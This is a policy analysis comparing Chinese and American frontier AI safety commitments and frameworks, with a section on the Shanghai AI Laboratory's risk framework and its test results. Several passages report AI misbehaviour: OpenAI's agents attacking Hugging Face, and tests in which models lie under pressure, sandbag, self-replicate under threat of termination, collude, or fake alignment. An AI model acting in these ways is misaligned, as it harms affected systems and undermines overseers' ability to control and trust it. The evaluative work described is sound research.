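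The pledge sets no deadline and requires no framework, so an analyst has to check it against individual releases. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model a year after signing. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an edition of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, found no sign that the company had tested the model for safety before releasing it. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* also found no documented testing.

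That doesn't prove that DeepSeek broke its promise to test, since the companies never promised to publish results. It is better evidence that DeepSeek broke the transparency clause, in which it agreed to inform the public about potential risks.

### The disputed second round

The follow-up to the AIIA commitments began in July 2025, and foreign observers disagree about what happened. By then China had set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing research institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that CnAISDA's founders presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought the government's main reason for backing it was probably to take part in global discussions. It suggested watching whether the World AI Conference in Shanghai that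 July produced concrete commitments.

On 26 July, CAICT and other members of the network used the conference to launch a "China AI Safety Commitments Framework". Despite its name, it is a list of general pledges, not the kind of safety framework that the Seoul signers committed to publish. *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), on the Chinese security news site Secrss, includes the full text and CAICT's account. The first five clauses are nearly the same as in the December 2024 version. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations, and a new seventh clause covers international cooperation.

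The original sixth clause covered agents and robots that might prove uncontrollable, but the new version mentions neither. CAICT presented the revision as an addition on frontier risks. It did add text on misuse, but it weakened the text on loss of control. The new version still contains no thresholds and no promise to halt.

AI Frontiers treated the July text as a second round of commitments and called DeepSeek's absence from it conspicuous. It would be worrying if DeepSeek had refused to repeat a promise it made seven months earlier. The opposing view is that the July text was only the alliance's plan for further work, so companies had nothing to sign yet. On this view DeepSeek was cooperating, because it and other large companies had just disclosed on CAICT's website how they had implemented the December commitments.

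Neither side is entirely right. The July text is more than a work plan, since it consists of pledges that its drafters call a code of conduct. But they issued it in the name of CnAISDA's members, and the published version doesn't list the companies that signed. CAICT wrote that it would next work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing, which could easily mean the companies that signed in December. An analyst shouldn't count DeepSeek's absence as a refusal without a dated list of the companies that signed the July text, or evidence that DeepSeek was invited to sign it.

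The July disclosures deserve more attention than the missing signature. The companies describe in them what they had done to carry out the pledge, which is evidence that the signers did not simply forget it. Although the disclosures are not safety frameworks, a reader can go through them clause by clause and separate statements outsiders could check, such as the name of a safety team or a published test result, from general assurances that the company takes safety seriously.

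DeepSeek eventually went well beyond the AIIA text. According to 刘, its December 2026 policy includes a rule that the company will not go ahead with a release if it finds the risks unacceptable. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, yet it has published the kind of document that Z.ai promised in 2024 and had still not produced two years later. Foreign analysts who used the list of Seoul signers to predict which Chinese developer would publish first would have been wrong.

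### The American record at the White House

American companies also have a mixed record on an earlier set of promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as outside testing, protecting model weights and safety reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

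*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled all the evidence that counted in its favour.

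The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Some of these zeros are misleading, because companies have good reason not to publish every detail of their defences against theft. Others reflect a badly designed pledge, since the White House asked companies that mostly don't develop models to make the same promise as companies that do.

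A score of 53% therefore means that American companies had publicly shown they were keeping only about half of their promises, not that they had broken the rest. The companies had explicitly promised public reporting under just one of the eight commitments, so the researchers were holding them to a higher standard than they had agreed to. Still, a foreign government such as China's has to work with public evidence, so it can't tell an unreported safeguard from a missing one.

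The AIIA's scheme was better designed for follow-up than the White House's, even though its signers had promised less. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them, and suggested requiring companies to report on their progress, for instance six months after signing. The Chinese alliance's signers published disclosures after seven months, and CAICT planned tests to follow. Wang and colleagues also recommended giving outsiders a way to verify what companies report, which the Chinese scheme lacked.

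The latest pledge is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the initial signers as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands, four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

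## Reading an American developer's safety framework

Nine of the eleven American companies that signed the Seoul commitments wrote a safety framework, and the leading ones have since rewritten theirs. An analyst who wants to quote a framework first has to find the version in effect.

### Finding the current version

As of early December 2026, the newest versions appear to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.4 (in effect since 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* version 2 (dated 15 April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1 (dated 17 April 2026).

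A downloaded copy of the policy can quickly go out of date. Anthropic still listed version 3.3 as current on 1 July, so an analyst who downloaded the policy that day had an old copy a week later. The web page that lists the current version also links to "redlines", which are copies with the changes marked. Reading those is the fastest way to see what Anthropic has added or removed.

Google's latest update was easier to miss. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, points out that this was the only version Google released without a press release. Instead, Google DeepMind (2025) added a note to its September 2025 announcement of version 3.0. Five months later, the trade journalist Luis Rijo found that version 3.1 was still the newest (*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, 2026).

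OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, and OpenAI no longer thinks it is enough. In August 2026, after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework and bring together safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. No new version seems to have appeared since, so version 2 is still the one to quote, with a warning that it may be replaced.

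Comparisons by outsiders also go out of date. METR's *Common Elements* is the best guide to what the frameworks share, but its December 2025 edition quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's. METR recorded then that Anthropic had conditions for halting both release and development, but Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026.

An analyst may also need a second document from each company. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and covers California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. California can penalize a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary document may have less legal force than a foreign reader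 would assume.

### Using METR's list as a reading guide

METR found nine common elements in the twelve frameworks it examined: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for evaluations, accountability, and a procedure for updates. All twelve covered deployment safeguards, accountability and updates. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities, and xAI's did not.

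The list is a good guide for a first reading, but two frameworks can share an element and differ greatly in strength. For example, thresholds depend on how bad a harm has to be before the company counts it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Google gives no figure. California's law, SB 53, starts at more than 50 people or $1 billion. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall below OpenAI's definition of severe.

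Developers also assess and report on different timetables. Google assesses a new model against its thresholds before the first release outside the company, but it may skip this for a small release to trusted testers. It reassesses later versions only if they seem substantially more capable. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The release of a new Claude model without a full Risk Report does not by itself mean that Anthropic has missed a deadline.

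When reading about the security of weights, it is useful to check which thieves the developer is preparing for. Google acknowledges that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. But for such a model it recommends security aimed at insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google argues that automated defences could limit the harm from a stolen model, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. This might alarm American officials, and Chinese officials too, since China is not the only state that could steal a model.

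The Meta and xAI frameworks that METR quoted in December 2025 differ in the risks they cover and in how firmly each company commits to act. Meta covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so its framework had no threshold for a model that speeds up AI research or escapes control. Meta did promise to stop development if a model reached the framework's critical level and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI covered malicious use and loss of control, and relied heavily on scores from standard tests. But the introduction to its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which is a much weaker commitment than "will".

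### Following cyberattacks through three frameworks

The best way to compare frameworks is to choose one danger and trace what each company would have to do about it. Cyberattacks are a good choice because recent models are already very capable of them.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None specifically for cyberattacks | "High": the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. "Critical": it attacks many well-defended systems without human help | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause extra harm "at severe scale" |
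| Evidence | No specific test | Evaluations and expert judgement | "Early warning" evaluations, expert judgement and other information |
| What must follow | Nothing specific to cyberattacks | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Adequate security, plus safeguards and a written safety case before outside release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
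| Who stands above them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they must approve only some decisions | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees decisions | Google doesn't say |

Most surprisingly, Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though its Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The policy's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage their surroundings, and automated research. METR had listed cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 of the policy covered. Anthropic says the policy is for the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and isn't meant to be comprehensive. The company can still restrict a dangerous hacking model, but outsiders can't predict from the policy when it would.

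OpenAI's thresholds are the most detailed. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, given suitable tools, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction.

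*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also warned that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. That is a serious gap, because a criminal group might do plenty of damage with a very good AI assistant that doesn't meet a definition based on automation.

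OpenAI's rule halts "further development" of a Critical model, but OpenAI also writes the standard that would end the halt. The company designated its Astra model Critical on 1 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, when it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, it was continuing some of the model's training under tighter security while other work remained paused. The rule leaves unclear whether "further development" includes training under stronger controls or tests of the safeguards themselves. An analyst therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether OpenAI would have been complying if Astra had already been designated Critical.

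Google adds a step by setting an "alert threshold" slightly below each of its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and writes a response plan. If Google decides the risk is acceptable and the main threshold is still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This could be sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it means a foreign government shouldn't assume that an alert will lead to new safeguards.

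Google also doesn't require its deployment safeguards for internal use or further development of a model that crosses the cyber threshold, although it does require adequate security. It deals with some internal dangers through a separate threshold for models that might evade oversight. OpenAI requires safeguards against misbehaviour before it uses a High cyber model widely inside the company. The Hugging Face attack shows why internal use matters. The public had no access to the OpenAI model involved, and OpenAI's framework did not prevent the attack.

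Google tells readers the least about who makes decisions. Its governance section is a single paragraph that describes the structure as "well-established and comprehensive" but names no committee or officer. The review of version 3.1 called the section thin, which seems fair.

### Thresholds described in words

In most American frameworks, a threshold is a description of what a model can do, not a number. People inside the company weigh test scores as evidence of whether a model meets that description, so the common phrase "scored above the threshold" is misleading.

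OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity, for example, doesn't include a test score. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest set up for testing, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI responded to the increase by planning as though each new model could reach High.

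The same thing happened a level higher with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* cited internal evaluations and expert assessments, and concluded that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, it had run more evaluations and decided that the model met the threshold. These are different findings, and an analyst should record which one the developer made and when.

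Anthropic's framework used to include more numbers. According to its changelog, version 2.0, in October 2024, removed a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and another about keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to support such precise figures. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. This change may well produce better decisions, since a fixed test can miss a new danger, but it makes the decisions harder for outsiders to check.

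Even a threshold with a number in it can depend on judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. But Anthropic itself has to estimate what a normal year would have looked like. It revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, admitting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

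In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. One day earlier, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. A reader who saw only one would get a badly incomplete picture.

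The EU's Code of Practice may push companies towards more exact thresholds. METR quotes a provision that requires signers to define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. xAI already uses quantitative thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that it doesn't tie them to release decisions. Even a precise threshold isn't much use if the company doesn't have to act when a model exceeds it.

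### Clauses that depend on competitors

All three main frameworks allow the developer to consider what other companies do. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can use an equally capable model that lacks them. The clauses differ in what a competitor must do to trigger them and what the developer may do in response.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced a clause under which OpenAI may "adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A news report, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), linked the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the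 overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public announcement is the most valuable condition for a foreign reader, because it is the only one that outsiders can easily check.

Google's clause is easier to miss because it is part of how Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google may consider what other publicly available models can do. For example, Google says that "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk. Google may also accept security weaker than it recommends if that security matches that of comparable models. The framework doesn't require Google to announce that it has used either argument, or to remain stricter than its competitors.

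Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a condition that is easy to overlook. If a competitor's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model did not do so uniquely.

Suppose a Chinese developer released the weights of a model that could automate major cyberattacks, and anyone could run it without guardrails. Google could cite that model as a reason to accept weaker safeguards on Gemini. OpenAI could lower its requirements too, but it would have to say so and remain more protective. Anthropic's threshold table would not change, because it has no row for cyberattacks.

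### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise in any framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what anyone else was doing. Version 2.0 loosened many details but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

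Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". The two can differ greatly. For example, if AI could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security strong enough to resist very well-resourced attackers. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to extend roughly its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers.

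Anthropic's main reason is that stopping alone wouldn't keep the world safe. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also argued that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that one company could hardly meet the highest security levels by itself.

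The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, and there are good reasons to agree. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing ahead, because that is when a company will be most tempted to continue. Anthropic gave up its firm commitment to pause in that situation, which it expected to face but acknowledged had "not yet arisen".

The disagreement is largely about what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped. If they would overtake it and behave more recklessly, the company's argument is strong, especially against a long pause. If a public halt by a leading developer would push governments to act or make competitors hesitate, the old promise was worth keeping. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can know which would happen. Anthropic also seems much less likely to lose the lead after a short delay than after a long one, so it could have kept a narrower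 promise.

Version 3 replaces the old promise with more disclosure and some conditional commitments. Anthropic must publish its reasoning in Risk Reports and report on its progress towards public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to help oversee Anthropic, must both approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous.

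Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risks were contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic would then delay until its precautions were at least as good as theirs.

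Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help create a new biological weapon would not trigger either promise unless it also crossed that threshold. Neither promise covers the most likely kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had since done something similar. The policy is therefore a poor guide to the most that Anthropic will do. It better shows what outsiders can hold the company to, which is now less than before.

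### How the clauses read from Beijing

A Chinese official would have little doubt that the competitors the American companies have in mind include Chinese ones. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also called for a slower pace and for coordination with China on safety, while maintaining export controls. The official could see this as an offer to cooperate on the condition that China stays behind.

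The competitor clauses make American companies' restraint depend partly on how Chinese developers behave, and the American companies judge that behaviour themselves. OpenAI decides whether a Chinese release is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable, and Google decides whether a Chinese model is similarly capable. Chinese developers have no right to see the evidence or to object. An American official would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese framework that let DeepSeek relax its safeguards whenever it thought OpenAI had been careless.

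The clauses also give Chinese companies a reason to publish their safeguards. Anthropic's second promise to delay applies only if there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors are managing the danger. A Chinese company that publishes nothing provides no such evidence, however good its private safeguards may be, so Anthropic would be free to continue. Publishing them would remove one justification for continuing, but it would not be enough to bind Anthropic, because xAI and any other company with a highly capable model would have to make an equally strong case.

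An official could fairly criticize Anthropic for promising restraint when that was easy and withdrawing the promise once it became hard to keep, and could use this to dismiss the American frameworks. But the withdrawal is also evidence of some honesty. A cynical company could have left the old promise on its website and relied on a vague threshold to avoid ever having to keep it. Anthropic instead published the change, explained it and accepted the criticism. A Chinese reader can therefore trust the current text somewhat more, though it promises less.

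## Reading the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Before DeepSeek released its policy in December 2026, this was the Chinese document that most resembled an American safety framework. It sets thresholds and tells developers to suspend work on a model that is too dangerous, while the AIIA commitments do neither.

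The laboratory has also applied the framework to other developers' models, including American ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested another 13 in an update with the same title.

### Who wrote it and whom it binds

The laboratory is close to Chinese regulators. In 2025, after the government issued version 2.0 of its own AI safety framework, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, published a commentary about it on the internet regulator's website, and China Daily quoted the commentary.

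The authors also have good connections abroad. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, on the steering committee of an international report on AI safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the American developers' industry group, are also members. All three take part as individuals, so their membership doesn't commit their organisations to anything.

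The framework is a nonbinding proposal for developers of general-purpose AI, so a company that ignores it breaks no law or promise.

No company appears to have adopted the framework in full. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published rules as of June 2026, so none of the three had publicly adopted it by then. DeepSeek's December policy, which draws on the framework's red lines, is the closest any company has come since.

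A stronger claim appears on Zhou's web page at Tsinghua University, which describes the test report by Chen and colleagues as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions". But the page doesn't name the institutions, and a safety institution using a test report is very different from a developer agreeing to hold back a model.

The framework could most easily bind the laboratory itself, which also trains models. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) presents one built to show that safety and capability can improve together. Neither test report includes SafeWork-R1 or any other model from the laboratory. Testing for the first report ended two weeks before the SafeWork-R1 paper came out, but timing does not explain the omission from the second. If the laboratory published zones for its own models before releasing them, readers could see how it applies the framework when it has a stake in the result.

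### How the method works

The framework divides risk management into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results against the thresholds, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process. General risk-management standards such as ISO 31000, which companies in many industries use, follow a similar order. American AI companies developed their frameworks more independently of such standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares company frameworks with international standards and finds both overlap and differences.

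In the first stage, the developer considers four kinds of risk. The laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, gives a different source of danger for each:

- Misuse, where the danger comes from malicious outsiders.
- Loss of control, where it comes from the model's own tendency to undermine human control.
- Accidents, where a person or a model makes a mistake in a setting such as critical infrastructure.
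- Systemic risks, where existing institutions are badly suited to the technology.

To analyse a risk, the evaluator looks at the deployment environment (where the model would run), the threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do). The same model can be harmless in one environment and dangerous in another. For example, a model that can write attack code is much more worrying if it can also run the code on a live network.

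This analysis is awkward for developers who release open weights, as most Chinese developers do, because they then can't control where the model is deployed or who uses it.

The analysis leads to two kinds of threshold. Chen and colleagues describe red lines as unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. Yellow lines are meant to give a warning before an unacceptable outcome occurs. The two lines create three zones.

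| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red line | Strengthen the safeguards and control the release |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, release or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

The yellow line appeared before the framework, in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed basic testing alone for models below the line and stricter safety measures for more advanced ones. The "law" is the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would give a 45° line on a graph of one against the other. The paper presents the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's, so the resemblance to American frameworks is deliberate.

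### Following a cyberattack from scenario to zone

Cyberattacks are a good example because they also allow a comparison with the American frameworks. Suppose a criminal wants to break into a hospital's servers and demand a ransom. The threat source is a malicious outsider. The environment might be the criminal's own computer, where the model has hacking tools and an internet connection. The capability that matters depends on how much of the work the model does.

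Liu and colleagues distinguish "uplift" from "autonomy". In uplift, a person stays in charge and the model makes that person a better hacker. In autonomy, the model carries out the whole attack, from studying the target to achieving the final goal. Measuring uplift separately covers the danger from people who hack with a model's help, which OpenAI's thresholds could miss because they are based on automation.

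The laboratory measures uplift with capture-the-flag exercises from CyBench, an existing collection. In these exercises, the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The laboratory measures autonomy with simulated targets from a collection called PACEbench, where the model has to find a weakness and turn it into a working attack.

The evaluator then compares the results with the two lines. In the first report, no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, so all 18 were in the green zone. Under the framework, their developers could release them normally as far as this risk was concerned. If one had crossed the yellow line, its developer would have needed stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, perhaps with private weights or access limited to trusted customers.

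The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the exercises to a real attack on a hospital. Uplift means an improvement in what a person can do, but in these exercises the model works alone. A more direct test would give the model to one group of hackers and compare them with a similar group who didn't have it. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and the laboratory acknowledges that the exercises are a proxy, but the results don't measure how much a criminal would gain.

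The results also went out of date quickly. In the second report, whose testing period ended on 31 January 2026, models solved easy and medium exercises fast but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra have since far surpassed that performance, so the July 2025 finding that every model was green is very weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

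### What the two rounds of tests found

Of the 18 models in the first report, nine were American, one was French and eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The second report covered eight Chinese models and five American ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. It added models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent, but tested none from DeepSeek. Its text still mentions DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, apparently left over from the first report, so its table of models is a better guide to what was tested.

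| Risk area | What the tests look for | Result in July 2025 | What the February 2026 report added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers; carrying out attacks alone | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 more attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge; finding errors in laboratory procedures | Most models might be yellow | Nothing |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow | Ten newer models |
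| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | The effect of flawed training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pretending to share the developer's goals | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that pick up unsafe habits |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | A model under repeated threat of termination |
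| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone given | Nothing |

No model reached a red zone in the first report. But Chen and colleagues found that safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually worsened in newer models. They didn't assign collusion a zone because it can't be judged from one model's capabilities alone.

The summary groups these results by risk area and doesn't identify which reasoning models were rated yellow, so an American official can't use it to argue that Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones, or the reverse.

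The first report compared the models' general abilities using twelve standard tests. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini both scored 86.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition. On GAIA, which tests whether a model can use tools to complete multi-step tasks, o4-mini scored 61.2% and R1 scored 50.3%. That gap matters more for safety than the tie in mathematics, because autonomous attacks and self-replication require a model to complete long series of actions.

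The American models in the first report were not the strongest available. The laboratory tested Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet but not the larger Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but not 2.5 Pro. The finding of "No red lines crossed" therefore did not cover the entire frontier, even in July 2025.

The result on biological and chemical weapons should interest a foreign government most. The researchers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said they would need more detailed work to decide. Their tests measured what the models knew, whether they could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and how often they refused dangerous requests. A high refusal rate offers little reassurance about an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

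The second report did not update this area. There may be good reasons, since such tests need specialists and published details could help an attacker. Still, the laboratory's most troubling uncertainty was unresolved seven months later, when the models were considerably better.

The second report is more useful on persuasion and deception. Liu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models were much better than earlier generations at changing other AI models' opinions. A new training method reduced shifts in models' opinions by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities.

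On deception, the researchers found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of its training examples were flawed. This is a particular concern with open-weight models, because a company could unintentionally make a downloaded model less honest by retraining it on poor data.

The researchers also found that agents that store memories and build their own tools could learn unsafe shortcuts. Reminding these agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. But agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, didn't seem to behave less safely after contact with other agents.

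### Checking which version a source means

In April 2026 the laboratory's project page listed version 1.5 as current and called it an incremental update from 1.0. The page describes the update as a safety report on newer models and benchmarks, so the change was mainly to the tests, not the rules for developers. The other big addition was a set of methods for reducing the risks. In one, an attacking AI and a defending AI take turns so that the defender learns to repair weaknesses in a computer system.

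The second report is less useful than the first in one respect. The first report's main table gave a risk zone for most of its tests, but neither the equivalent table nor the abstract in the second report gives any. Readers can learn that the newer models are more persuasive, but not whether any of them should now be released under stricter conditions, which developers need to know if they are to base decisions on the framework.

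An analyst who sees "version 2.0" should check what the number refers to. TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on 19 July 2026. The platform tracks Concordia AI's own evaluations of models. Neither the TC260 document nor the platform is a new version of the framework that Concordia AI wrote with the laboratory.

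### How its thresholds compare with American ones

The Shanghai framework is firmer than the American ones about the highest level of risk. A developer with a model in the red zone must suspend development, release or both until the risk is adequately reduced. Chen and colleagues mention no exception for what competitors do, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let themselves consider their competitors in some circumstances.

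But the laboratory gives up very little by writing such a rule for other organisations. It doesn't have a commercial product on the scale of Claude or Gemini, so its rule is weaker evidence of restraint than the same rule would be from Alibaba.

The yellow line resembles Google's alert threshold, but crossing it has clearer consequences. Google promises only an analysis and a plan, while the Shanghai framework calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. It would still be hard to hold a company to this, because "controlled" could mean anything from a short delay to permanently keeping the weights private.

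OpenAI's cyber thresholds are more precise about capability than the Shanghai framework's, and OpenAI's framework also specifies who decides on a release. The Shanghai framework is written for a whole industry, so it can't specify who decides at each company. A Chinese company that adopted it would have to settle that itself.

The laboratory tests for more kinds of danger than any of the three main American frameworks covers. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, though Google's framework covers harmful manipulation. None of the three has a threshold for groups of AI agents that commit fraud together. But the laboratory's seven test areas leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, which California's law includes, and accidents, which are one of the four kinds of risk in the laboratory's own framework.

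### What an American reader can learn from it

The framework and its tests are good evidence that some Chinese researchers worry about the same dangers as their American counterparts. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, and use testing software from the British government's AI safety institute. They test whether models hide their abilities, copy themselves or pretend to share their developers' goals. Either report should convince American officials that "AI safety" in China doesn't always mean censorship.

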